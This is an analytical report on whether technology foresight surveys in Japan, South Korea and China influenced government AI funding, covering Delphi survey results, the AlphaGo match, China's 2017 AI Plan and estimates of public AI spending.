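The Fifth Basic Plan, for 2016 to 2020, introduced Society 5.0 and aimed for about 26 trillion yen of government research spending across all fields. The tenth survey came out just before the plan and could have influenced it. The survey's new field on the "service-oriented society" and its emphasis on data in every field resemble the plan's vision. But NISTEP says it created the new field partly in response to trends such as Industry 4.0, a German programme for connecting factories to computer networks, so the resemblance may come from a shared foreign influence.

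The Moonshot programme funds ambitious research with goals for 2050, among them robots that learn and act on their own. The government gave it an initial fund of 100 billion yen in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2018, to cover all its goals, not only AI. NISTEP published the eleventh survey in November 2019, and the government chose the first goals two months later. So the survey could have affected the choice of goals but came too late to affect the creation of the fund.

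Parliament passed Japan's AI law in May 2025. It promotes AI research and use, and requires the government to write a national AI plan. In slides on research policy for the 2030s (*2030年代を見据えた情報科学技術の推進について*), the education and science ministry (2025) attributes the law to concern that Japan was behind in developing and using AI. NISTEP published its new Delphi results that May, too late for the bill's drafters to use. The results were available by the time the cabinet approved the AI plan in December.

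Japan's AI budget then rose from 196.9 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 502.7 billion yen in fiscal 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's summary (*令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*). Of the 2026 total, 387.3 billion yen is for a single new industry ministry project, which will develop foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Without that project, the total would have fallen to 115.4 billion yen.

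This increase is far above any general growth in research spending, and it came after the 2025 survey. The Cabinet Office names the AI law and the AI plan as its basis. The choice of robots does fit the 2019 survey, in which experts gave their highest ratings to technology for relieving labour shortages and thought Japan relatively strong in assistive robots. But both the shortages and Japan's strength in robots were widely known without a Delphi survey. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office justifies AI and robots by pointing to the loss of about 15 million working-age people outside Tokyo over 30 years, and it cites a report from the Mizuho financial group on the labour that the technology could save. If ministers had been following the 2025 ranking, battery recycling and flood control would have had a stronger claim to a sudden increase than foundation models.

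The Seventh Basic Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is the most likely place to find the twelfth survey's influence, because NISTEP ran the survey partly to inform such plans. Yumiko Kajiwara, who headed the survey's main committee, also sat on the council that drafts the plans. The Delphi results were available eight months before the January 2026 draft, but the final report of the whole foresight exercise came out on 6 March, only three weeks before the cabinet approved the plan.

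The plan's target is 60 trillion yen in government research spending across all fields over five years, or 180 trillion including companies. It also includes a section on "AI for Science", the use of AI to speed up research. The experts' support for this was uneven. AI that searches for new materials scored 82 out of 100, but AI that forms and tests hypotheses scored 72 and AI that proposes experiments scored 73, both among the lowest scores for AI topics in the survey. The ministry argued for AI for Science on the grounds that other countries were already preparing for it and that Japan's research had weakened.

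### Did the surveys lead?

On this evidence, the surveys mostly followed AI funding. They were at best supporting evidence for a policy that ministries had adopted because of deep learning, ChatGPT and foreign competition. The missing citations are some reason to think so, but the strongest reason is that the centres and most of the programmes existed before AI became prominent in the surveys.

NISTEP conducted the 2005 survey in direct contact with the council preparing the next Basic Plan, which was about as close to policymakers as the programme ever came. That survey contained one AI topic, the emotional chip, so planners who followed it would have had no reason to prepare for deep learning. A weak link to policymakers therefore doesn't explain the surveys' small role.

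In stem cell research, by comparison, the experts did foresee a breakthrough. The 2005 survey included a topic on turning ordinary body cells back into stem cells, which Kishimoto and colleagues identify as the idea behind iPS cells. The topic scored 71 out of 100, and 93 per cent of respondents thought the United States was ahead. Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto made such cells from mice in 2006 and from humans in 2007. Japan already had a regenerative medicine programme, but the government expanded its support and created special zones for medical research only after Yamanaka's success. The survey topic seems to have had little effect on funding before then.

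## How did South Korea turn foresight into AI funding?

South Korean law requires the government to use its foresight surveys, so the country is a better test of such surveys' influence than Japan, where policymakers hardly knew their own country's surveys existed. In South Korea, the results reach the people who divide up the research budget. But the 2010–11 survey, whose path into policy is the best documented, gave them almost nothing on AI. The government announced a trillion-won AI programme in 2016, two days after the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol ended.

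### A survey that ministers must use

In 1971, the year of Japan's first survey, a state research institute and the Korean futures society studied what Korea might be like in 2000 (Jin and Fang, 2018, *South Korea's Science and Technology Foresight and Its Enlightenment to China*). Regular surveys began in 1994, when a science policy institute ran one modelled on Japan's. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) later took over the surveys.

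The Framework Act on Science and Technology made the surveys compulsory in 2001. The report on the fourth survey, *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012), reprints the rules. Article 13 requires the government to forecast trends in science and technology regularly and to reflect the results in policy. A decree sets the interval at five years, assigns the forecasting to KISTEP and requires the Basic Plan to use the results. It also requires ministers to use the forecasts, or surveys of their own, to identify core technologies and to support those technologies in their research programmes.

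These rules don't specify how closely a plan must follow a survey to "reflect" it. But officials took the link seriously enough to change the timetable. The third survey, from 2004, did not fit the planning calendar, so KISTEP revised it in 2007 for the plan that began in 2008.

Besides foresight, KISTEP lists among its main functions allocating the government's research budget, evaluating research programmes and conducting feasibility studies for new ones. It can therefore use its own survey results in its budget work.

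The table draws on *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015) and, for the fifth survey, on Jin and Fang. Korean reports call the topics "future technologies".

| Survey published | Future technologies | Looks ahead to | Second-round respondents | Basic Plan it was meant to inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,174 | 2015 | 1,198 | none |
| 1999 | 1,155 | 2025 | 1,444 | none |
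| 2004 | 761 | 2030 | 3,322 | second (2008–12), after revision |
| 2012 | 652 | 2035 | 5,450 | third (2013–17) |
| 2016 | 267 | 2040 | 3,621 | fourth (2018–22) |

### From 652 technologies to 120

The fourth survey began with society rather than technology. A committee of 21 social scientists and technologists identified eight "megatrends", including ageing populations, climate change and the rise of China, and worked out what Koreans would need as a result. Panels in eight fields then named technologies that could meet those needs by 2035. Of the 652 technologies they settled on, 601 were chosen to meet a social need. The panels included the other 51 because they expected them to emerge from scientific progress anyway.

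KISTEP sent its questionnaire to 68,991 experts in Korea and abroad, and 6,248 of them answered the first round. The questions were much like Japan's, and included one on whether the government needed to invest. When asked what the government should do first, more experts chose increasing research funding (31.6 per cent) than any other answer.

Committees responsible for the national research budget then reviewed the 652 technologies with the ministries that fund research. They produced a list of 120 "national strategic technologies". The third Basic Plan adopted the list under five headings, including new industries based on information technology and a healthy old age. Planners also drew up a roadmap for developing these technologies.

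This is a much firmer link between a survey and a priority list than anything in the Japanese record, because people with power over the budget worked directly from the survey's results. However, it does not prove that the experts' ratings decided the outcome. Choi and Choi, who both headed offices at KISTEP, do not say which technologies the reviewers dropped or why. They also note that each new administration brings a new Basic Plan, so the list had to suit an incoming president's programme as well.

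### What the list had on AI

Information, electronics and communication had 55 entries, the fewest of the eight fields, while agriculture, forestry and fisheries had 95. Choi and Choi explain that if a technology merely used computing, the panels filed it under the field that would apply it, so the low number does not mean the experts thought computing unimportant.

The same filing rule helped to scatter AI across different fields. The words "artificial intelligence" (*ingong jineung*) appear in entries for a farming robot, a construction robot and an artificial eye, but in none of the 55 information entries.

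Several other entries described things AI systems later did. One was automatic interpretation with 90 per cent accuracy, using statistical models built from a huge body of text in several languages. Others were speech recognition that works for any speaker, a car that drives itself, and a factory robot that understands ordinary language. Another entry described an "intelligent computer" that would use neural networks and fuzzy inference, a way of reasoning with statements that are only partly true.

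The panels foresaw some important uses of AI, and a ministry could have used the list to justify a translation project or a driverless car. But the list gave it little reason to fund AI as a field, or the general learning methods that now underlie all of these uses. The report came out in February 2012, a few months before the image-recognition contest that set off the deep learning boom.

Japan's 2010 survey had also missed AI, and the two failures were connected because KISTEP gave its panels the Japanese list to work from. The panels also received the previous Korean list, a survey of Korean researchers, and data on papers and patents. Most of this material described what researchers were already doing or had already predicted, so it was a poor guide to a sudden change.

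### Scoring Korea against its rivals

Once a technology is on the strategic list, officials check how far Korea is behind. The technology level evaluation, which also has its legal basis in the Framework Act, compares Korea with the United States, China, Japan and the European Union every two years. Analysts study papers and patents, and then experts answer a two-round Delphi survey. The experts judge Korea's level as a percentage of the leader's and separately estimate how many years Korea would need to catch up.

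Choi and Choi say that the people who write the technology roadmaps use these results. Because the regular evaluation covers technologies already on the list, the scores affect how the government pursues a technology more than whether it chooses it. If the panels overlook a field, the evaluation may not reveal the mistake.

A score also does not determine how a government should respond. The fourth survey included a similar comparison, which put Korea at 63.4 per cent of the leading country's level on average and the United States ahead in 495 of the 652 technologies. Korea's best score was 90 per cent, for a new type of memory chip. Of the technologies that experts expected within five to ten years, 72 per cent had scores above 60. Choi and Choi took this as a sign that Korea could join the leaders with more research. They could have used lower scores to argue that Korea needed to spend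 more to avoid falling behind.

IITP, a state agency that plans research in information technology, later carried out an evaluation of this kind for AI, the internet of things, big data, 3D printing and intelligent robots in *4차 산업혁명을 선도하는 주요 기술 대상 기술수준평가 및 기술수준 향상방안*. The title also mentions ways to raise Korea's level. By then AI was on the agenda as one of the main technologies of the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular term for the spread of AI, robots and connected devices through the economy.

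### Two days after the match

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. On 17 March President Park Geun-hye announced a large increase in support for AI. The government would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. It would also pay for core projects at a research centre that private companies were setting up near Seoul. Park created a council to reform research policy.

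Samsung, LG Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Hyundai Motor joined the centre. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reports that each of the six planned to contribute about 3 billion won. The total, about 18 billion won, was less than 2 per cent of what the government promised.

Park herself gave the match as a reason. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her calling the country lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI in time.

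Officials are unlikely, though, to have put together six companies, a research centre and a five-year budget in two days. The idea of a national AI policy was already circulating. Kim (2016), of a state electronics research institute, had submitted *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* to a journal on 15 February, more than three weeks before the first game. The paper compares what other countries were doing and calls for long-term basic research, training and help with bringing AI to market. The match probably made an existing plan larger, faster or easier to approve.

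Even so, the match did more for AI funding than the surveys had. The last published survey was four years old and barely mentioned AI, whereas ministers could point to a match that the whole country had watched. The match may mainly have brought the funding forward. Japan had opened its first new AI centre ten months earlier without any such shock, and South Korea would probably have followed before long.

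The trillion won was also only an announced total and may have included programmes already running. Not everyone expected the money to be enough. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* reports that some observers thought South Korea had already missed its chance to gain an edge in AI.

### The surveys after AlphaGo

The match took place during the fifth survey, which KISTEP carried out in 2015 and 2016. Analysts also searched 26 million items from the previous four years of Korean media for important keywords, so news coverage fed into the survey before experts answered any questions. A high rating for AI in 2016 would therefore be weak evidence of foresight.

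The fifth survey added an estimate of each innovation's "tipping point", when its use spreads from researchers and enthusiasts to ordinary people. A popular book based on the results, *기술이 세상을 바꾸는 순간* (2017), presents these dates as a way to prepare for the fourth industrial revolution and an "intelligent information society". The survey was meant to inform the Basic Plan that began in 2018.

In May 2018 the science ministry announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure up to 2022. This time the survey could have had some influence, since its results had been available for more than a year. But the two reasons OpenGov Asia reports, catching up with other countries in the region and depending less on foreign technology, would have applied without a survey.

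The government started a new list of "national essential strategic technologies" in 2021, before KISTEP published its sixth survey in 2022.

### A strategic list with legal force

A law to promote national strategic technologies took effect in September 2023. That December, the government confirmed 12 fields, including AI, and 50 narrower technologies within them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Official Confirmation of 12 National Strategic Technologies to Lead Korea's Future*. The other fields included semiconductors, batteries, hydrogen and quantum technology. Like Japan's four priority areas of 2001, these fields are so broad that most funding decisions have to be made later.

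By February 2024 each field had a roadmap with goals for 2030, but a place on the list did not guarantee a new project. The first six flagship projects covered small nuclear reactors, batteries, 6G networks, lunar exploration, air taxis and quantum technology, and none was specifically for AI. The next group of four included an AI project, K-Cloud, which would build cloud computing on AI chips and still had to pass a feasibility study, according to Asia Business Daily's *Completion of the 12th National Strategic Technology Roadmap*.

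The government began revising the list in May 2025. Financial News' *Ministry of Science and ICT to Refine '12 National Strategic Technologies'* (2025) reports that the review would draw on other major countries' strategic lists, forecasts from foresight bodies around the world, and the views of Korean experts. Because the review starts from other countries' lists, Korea is likely to choose the same technologies, whatever its own survey finds.

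The committee in charge had 25 members, nine from the government and 16 from outside. The outsiders included people from SK Hynix, Hyundai Motor, Hanwha Aerospace, KT and LG. These companies know the technologies well, but they also stand to benefit from the list.

### NEXT and the money outside it

The revised list appeared in June 2026 as NEXT ("New, Emerging, and eXponential Technology"). It has 55 technologies in 10 areas. AI still has its own area, and "leading the AI transition" is one of three overall missions. Future materials now has its own area too, while robots and vehicles now share one, and security and networks share another.

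Digital Today reports that the government would spend 8.6 trillion won on research into national strategic technologies in 2026, with only part of it going to AI. By the end of that year, the government is also to designate the core programmes under the 2023 law. This designation matters more than the total for linking lists to budgets, because it gives the programmes priority when officials review the research budget and lets companies contribute a smaller share of the cost. New projects are due to start in 2027.

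Officials also compared 513 technologies covered by four laws on research, tax breaks, strategic industries and the protection of industrial secrets. Technologies covered by all four laws will get priority for research money, tax relief and help for industry. Digital Today attributes the changes in the list to global technological trends and the views of companies, researchers and ministries, and does not mention the KISTEP survey.

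The biggest AI commitment came in June 2025, a year before NEXT, when the science ministry presented the incoming government of Lee Jae-myung with a plan to invest about 16.1 trillion won in AI over five years. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide* describes the plan's priorities as advanced AI chips and skilled people. If the government carries it out, investment will average 3.2 trillion won a year, 16 times the annual average that Park promised in 2016, though the two plans cover different things.

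In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build Korean foundation models with state help. Later rounds were to eliminate the weaker teams. Like Japan's GENIAC scheme, the project was a response to the success of foreign language models, and it began between two national foresight surveys.

KISTEP is working on the seventh survey, which looks ahead to 2050. AI and digital transformation is one of five megatrends in its first-year results, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*. On the usual five-year cycle, this survey should inform the Sixth Basic Plan, which would begin in 2028. The law will require planners to reflect the survey's results, but the government has already committed to AI through NEXT and the 16-trillion-won plan.

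## Did China's 2017 AI plan come out of technology foresight?

The 2017 AI Plan came out of expert advice that was not based on a survey. By September 2016 China's science ministry had asked the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), a state body whose elected members advise the government, to draft a long-term AI strategy. The CAE had just finished a Delphi survey in which experts ranked big data and computing highest within information technology and did not single out AI. The strategy's drafters only had to decide which kinds of AI China should pursue, not how AI compared with other technologies.

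### Several foresight systems at once

South Korea has one national foresight survey, which ministers must use by law, whereas at least three bodies in China run their own exercises. Mu (2023), in *Foresight for Policy Making*, traces Chinese foresight back to the science plan for 1956–67, when more than a thousand leading scientists helped select technologies and set priorities using a method similar to Delphi.

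The science ministry has been surveying experts the longest, though less regularly than Japan. Yuan and Mu both list rounds in 1997–99 and the early 2000s, but none between 2005 and 2013. The surveys grew from 220 technologies in 1997–99 to 2,035 in 2013–15. Their organisers had much better access to power than Japan's. According to NISTEP, the science minister, Wan Gang, was also president of the institute that ran the 2013–15 round.

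The experts had good access but did not make the decisions. *China's technology foresight* (Gong and Cheng, 2010) describes how about 1,000 experts judged 483 topics in a survey for the 2006–20 national science plan. But officials gradually turned the plan towards "megaprojects", large programmes that the state directs towards a chosen goal. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) recounts that the dispute became public in 2004, when prominent Chinese scientists criticised the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. The finished plan had 16 megaprojects.

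The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs many of the country's research institutes, carried out its own foresight study to 2020 and then, in 2007–09, drew up roadmaps to 2050. Hong (2025), in *Artificial intelligence driven information technology system restructuring and reconstruction*, judges that some of the main forecasts in the academy's information technology roadmap have held up.

The CAE started this work later. It has studied the future of engineering about every five years with the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, looking ahead to 2030, then 2035, then 2040. The 2035 study matters most here because experts answered its questions shortly before the government decided to write an AI plan.

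### What the CAE's experts put first

*Technology Foresight on China's Engineering Science and Technology to 2035* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2035 exercise covered more than 800 technologies in 11 fields. *Technology Foresight on China's Information and Electronics Engineering Science and Technology* (An, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the results for one field. Experts answered a first round between August and October 2015 and a second between May and July 2016. Between rounds, the organisers cut the list from 51 items to 39 by merging some and dropping others.

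The experts rated each item's importance as a technology and its importance in use, meaning its value to the economy, society and national defence. An and colleagues called an item critical only if it ranked in the top five on both ratings. Three items qualified. The table gives their importance in use and China's research level, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Item | Rank in use, 2015 | Rank in use, 2016 | Score in use, 2016 | China's level, 2015 | China's level, 2016 |
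|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 7 | 1 | 94.6 | 42 | 36 |
| Advanced computing | 2 | 2 | 92.4 | 57 | 51 |
| Network linking satellites and ground | 18 | 3 | 91.8 | 26 | 35 |

The same three ranked as the most important general-purpose technologies. Big data was also the only one that An and colleagues singled out as potentially disruptive. AI was in none of these categories. Even if it appeared further down the list, that would not have given planners a reason to favour it over the other items. The ten other fields probably included some uses of AI, for example in advanced manufacturing, as South Korea's list did, but scattered uses are a weak reason to start a national AI programme.

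The experts arguably did rate AI highly under another name, since modern AI learns from large amounts of data. The head of the CAE's own AI study used AlphaGo as an example of turning big data into knowledge. The same argument applies to Japan's 2014 survey, where data topics scored better than AI ones. But a minister who had only the survey results would have funded databases and supercomputers.

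The first round, in 2015, is also better evidence of the experts' own foresight than the second. Delphi rounds are usually a few weeks apart, but these were separated by most of a year, during which officials were writing the 13th Five-Year Plan. An and colleagues describe intense discussion and "unifying thinking" across fields in that period. Between the rounds, big data rose from 21st to first in technological importance. China's estimated research level in satellite-and-ground networks rose by nine points, which An and colleagues attribute largely to the government's emphasis on the internet and its new megaprojects for 2030. The second-round answers therefore partly reflected existing government policy. In the 2015 round, only advanced computing of the three was near the top.

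### Fifteen megaprojects, then a sixteenth

On 20 July 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a science plan with 15 megaprojects running to 2030. In a briefing two days later, published by China's State Council (2016), the vice-minister for science, Li Meng, named several of them, including big data, the satellite-and-ground network, quantum communication, brain science, and smart manufacturing and robots. The plan had no separate project for AI. A second official mentioned AI once, as one of several strategic technologies.

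The science ministry had run its 2013–15 survey to inform this plan. If the survey's experts rated AI highly, that was not enough to get it a megaproject. *Vision-Driven Research on China's Engineering Science and Technology Development Strategy to 2040* (2024), by a CAE project team, says the CAE's earlier studies supported the five-year science plans and the case for the 2030 megaprojects. Even if that is right, the list of megaprojects they supported did not include AI.

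Things changed within six weeks, when the CAE met on 1 September 2016 to set up an expert committee for "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". Fudan University's notice *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that the science ministry had commissioned the CAE to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy for leading in AI by 2030. It also says that "the governor of China" had approved the idea, presumably a clumsy translation for someone in the national leadership. The committee already had a list of technical directions.

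Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and CAE member, set out the thinking behind them in a journal article that December. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, recommended five directions:

- Big data intelligence turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge.
- Crowd intelligence combines the efforts of many people over the internet, as Wikipedia does.
- Cross-media intelligence learns from text, images, sound and video together.
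- Hybrid intelligence joins people and machines, for example in surgery or through wearable devices.
- Autonomous systems include driverless vehicles and factory machines. Pan preferred these to robots modelled on people or animals, most of which he thought had failed in use.

Pan mainly argued that AI had failed in the past when it was out of step with the information around it. He based this partly on Japan's Fifth Generation project, which he said had cost $850 million, about twice Ishikawa's figure. He concluded that software and new ideas should lead AI, with hardware in support. By 2016 the internet, sensors and smartphones were producing the data that earlier projects had lacked, and Chinese demand was growing. He pointed to a search engine market of about 60 billion yuan in 2014 and to more than 330 Chinese cities building "intelligent city" systems.

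Pan was arguing for his own field. He did not compare AI with batteries or vaccines, and none of his 27 references is to a foresight survey. He and colleagues had proposed one of his five directions, cross-media computing, in 2008. Cuhls acknowledges that experts in foresight surveys want funding for their own subjects. The CAE's advice had the same weakness, but no large group of outsiders to offset it.

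The government nevertheless acted on the advice in February 2017, when it added AI 2.0 to the 15 megaprojects, as Ding describes. The State Council completed the AI plan on 8 July and released it on 20 July, exactly a year after approving the megaproject list without AI. The plan includes all five directions. In November the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a 27-member committee to advise on carrying it out. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Pan as the committee's head and 16 other members of the two academies. When the ministry invited bids for the AI megaproject in 2020 (*科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*), it still organised the work around the same five directions. Few foresight exercises have such a clear link between the experts' advice and the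 work a ministry offered to fund.

### The plan's goals

The plan sets goals for three dates. The table follows the English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | General aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies and uses leading the world | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
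| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and use, as its "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

Ding explains that these amounts are targets for gross output, which is everything an industry sells to final users and to other industries. They are not public spending. The first target, 150 billion yuan, was about $22.5 billion. Ding cites a market research estimate of 15 billion yuan for the whole Chinese AI industry in 2017, so the government was asking for a tenfold increase in three years.

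Whether the industry met such a target depends partly on what counts as "core" AI rather than a "related" industry, and the plan's distinction is unclear. Ding thinks the best guide is an earlier government plan, which treated basic research, chips and computer vision as core AI, and put smart cars, wearable devices and robots in separate categories. Reclassifying one large category could change the total by billions.

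By 2025, China was also to have AI with "autonomous learning ability" that achieved breakthroughs in many areas, its first AI laws, and a capacity to assess AI's safety. The plan's drafters ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, but acknowledged that it lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and was behind in high-end chips.

### Why the government acted when it did

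The CAE's role explains much of the plan's content, but not why ministers wanted a plan in the summer of 2016. Writers have offered several explanations, but some rely on events that happened too late to be the original cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August–October 2015 | First round of the CAE survey |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May–July 2016 | Second round of the CAE survey |
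| 20 July 2016 | State Council approves 15 megaprojects, none for AI alone |
| By 1 September 2016 | Science ministry commissions an AI strategy from the CAE |
| October 2016 | Obama administration publishes the first of three AI reports |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats the Chinese champion Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | State Council releases the AI plan |

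Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have prompted the strategy, which the CAE had already been working on for at least eight months. Officials evidently cared about the match, since Ding reports that the government banned media outlets from covering it.

The American reports also came too late to prompt the commission, although there is some evidence that the Chinese plan was a reply to them. According to Ding, Chinese searches for AI rose sharply when the first report came out, and some analysts found similarities between the reports and the plan. Researchers from the internet company Tencent and an institute under China's industry ministry wrote that China had "followed the United States and Canada" in releasing a national strategy. The plan's drafters justified it partly by saying that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy.

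But at least a month before the first report, the science ministry had asked for a strategy to lead by 2030 and the committee had its technical directions. American influence is more plausible at the later stages. The reports may have helped AI win its megaproject in February 2017 and affected what the drafters wrote about jobs, law and regulation. Ding calls American influence a reasonable hypothesis, but warns that it may rest on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that others interpret and react to events as we would.

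AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol fits the dates much better. Two professors who advised on the plan called it a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider AI policy at once, according to a news report that Ding cites. Chinese military researchers held a workshop on the match the following month. Yet the State Council left AI out of the 15 megaprojects it approved four months after the match. Officials had probably settled most of the list before the match, but the shock still took longer to affect policy than in Seoul, where the president announced her programme within two days. The experts in the CAE's survey also did not put AI near the top, although their second round began less than two months after the match ended.

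Some preparation may also have begun before the match. Wu, Lu and Zhu, who took part in various stages of the plan, give its dates as 2015–2030 in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (2020). This only weakly suggests an earlier start, since a plan's official starting year may not be the year when drafting began.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, say that China's large technology companies had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set targets. Ding cites figures showing that more Chinese AI companies were founded, and more money was invested in them, in 2014–16 than in all earlier years combined. Judging by the dates, this corporate investment could have led to the plan. Pan himself used this explanation, opening his article with the roughly 140 AI start-ups that companies such as Google and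 Apple had bought since 2011. The boom made AI attractive for a government to back, but it explains less well why the decision came between July and September 2016, since companies had already been investing for years.

Triolo and Webster, in their part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), think the science ministry also had its own reason for driving the plan, which was to stay relevant as it lost influence. An AI plan for 2016–18 had made the ministry and three other agencies, including the powerful economic planning commission, responsible for the industry. The 2017 plan put a new office for carrying it out inside the science ministry and, as Ding observes, did not mention the other three agencies. The ministry did not keep sole responsibility for long, because the government later brought in 15 offices, including the planning commission.

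The most convincing account combines these explanations. The company boom and the match with Lee Sedol made AI urgent, the science ministry saw an opportunity, and the CAE supplied a programme. Without the CAE, China would probably still have had an AI plan, since four agencies had already written one, but it would probably have been a different plan from this one. Companies or the economic planners would have had less reason to give crowd intelligence and cross-media computing the same standing as autonomous vehicles. The CAE's advice therefore influenced the direction of Chinese AI policy more than the decision to have one.

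The AI 2.0 study fits most definitions of foresight, since the state commissioned experts to look about 15 years ahead. But the large surveys are meant to compare technologies before choosing among them, and the study skipped that step, so a narrower definition could exclude it.

### AI in the surveys after 2017

AI became much more prominent in the CAE's foresight once the plan was in force. The exercise looking to 2040 began in 2021. *Methodology System and Application of Technology Foresight* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that experts considered more than 900 technologies over two Delphi rounds and selected 110 core ones. The CAE's project team put AI first in the overall strategy, ahead of low-carbon technology. The team's description of the new generation of AI closely follows the opening of the 2017 AI Plan, listing deep learning, cross-domain integration, human–machine collaboration,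 crowd intelligence and autonomous control.

In July 2025 the CAE published a list of nearly 300 technologies in information engineering and AI that it expects to become centres of activity within five to ten years, according to China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025). AI had been a national priority for eight years by then, so its prominence on the list is not evidence that the CAE's experts would have chosen it without the 2017 plan.

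## What did China's plan change in funding, research and companies?

The 2017 AI Plan created few new funding channels. Ministries, cities and state investment funds mostly redirected their existing programmes, and the big internet companies continued AI projects they had already begun. Government demand changed what some companies built, most clearly in facial recognition, but police forces were buying those systems before the plan existed. Government demand had much less influence on the development of large language models.

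### An office, four companies and many cities

According to Triolo and Goodrich, a 16-agency office under the science ministry carried out the plan, and three military organisations had seats in it. The ministry controlled most of the central government's research money, but Triolo and Goodrich judge the economic planning commission equally influential because it could quickly give grants to companies at its own discretion.

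In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to a "national team" and assigned each a field in which to build a platform for others to use. Alibaba got smart cities, Baidu autonomous vehicles, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice recognition. All four were already working in those fields, and Triolo and Goodrich thought officials were keen to take credit for the work.

The planning commission's list of AI projects to support in 2018 shows in more detail what officials wanted. Six of its 14 projects involved face or voice recognition, or computer vision more generally. Three were for robots or drones, two for managing traffic and city data, two for open deep learning platforms and one for a chip. It's unclear how much money came with a place on the list. Most of the companies already had ample venture capital, and Alibaba would almost certainly have built its city systems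 anyway.

Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan issued their own AI plans, mostly repeating the national themes. Some included funding. A development zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year to recruit talent, while Beijing announced an AI park in an outlying district, apparently without major resources. Local support has since widened to include vouchers for computing time and subsidies for AI models, as FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes.

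### A few billion dollars for research

In 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that total Chinese spending on AI systems would grow from $12 billion in 2017 to at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often mistook the $70 billion for a government research budget. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) gives a far lower figure for public research.

China does not publish a total for AI research spending, so researchers estimated how much of each part of the finance ministry's 2018 science spending went to AI. For basic research, they searched National Natural Science Foundation grants for terms such as "deep learning" and found them in projects that received 3.1 per cent of the money. For applied research, they read funding calls covering 594 sub-projects, of which 22 counted as AI under a strict definition and 85 under a broad one that included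 robots and "smart" systems. For defence, they assumed that the unexplained part of the science budget was military, that about 60 per cent of it went to research, and that AI's share of that research was similar to its share of civilian research.

| Part of the 2018 budget | Total (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
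| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence research (at most) | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |

The total comes to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold have very low confidence in that range and ask readers to rely only on its order of magnitude. They are much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year, and they put its spending on the same scale as what the US government planned for 2020.

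The estimate covers a single year, so it can't show whether AI research grew faster than other research after 2017, which we would need to know to judge whether the plan steered research. There was also too little public data to estimate AI spending in the megaprojects, including the AI megaproject, the programme that followed the CAE's advice most closely. The figures are slightly more informative about direction. The plan's drafters had named basic theory as one of China's main weaknesses, but basic research seems to have received a small fraction of the AI money, as it did of Chinese public research money in general.

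### The state as investor

Much larger sums appear in reports about government guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. An agency puts in some public money and persuades state companies, banks and private investors to add more. The fund then buys shares in companies.

Acharya and Arnold show that only a small part of an announced total may reach AI. They found 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other strategic technologies, with targets totalling $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, and at that rate the 48 funds would have raised at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, a fast pace, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018, most of it on other technologies. AI companies would have received $2 billion to $8 billion, under assumptions that Acharya and Arnold call generous, and only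 part of that would have paid for research.

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced government investments through up to four layers of funds until they reached a company that makes something. Between 2000 and 2023, state funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms. The definition of an AI firm is broad and includes any company whose registered business mentions terms such as "big data" or "automation".

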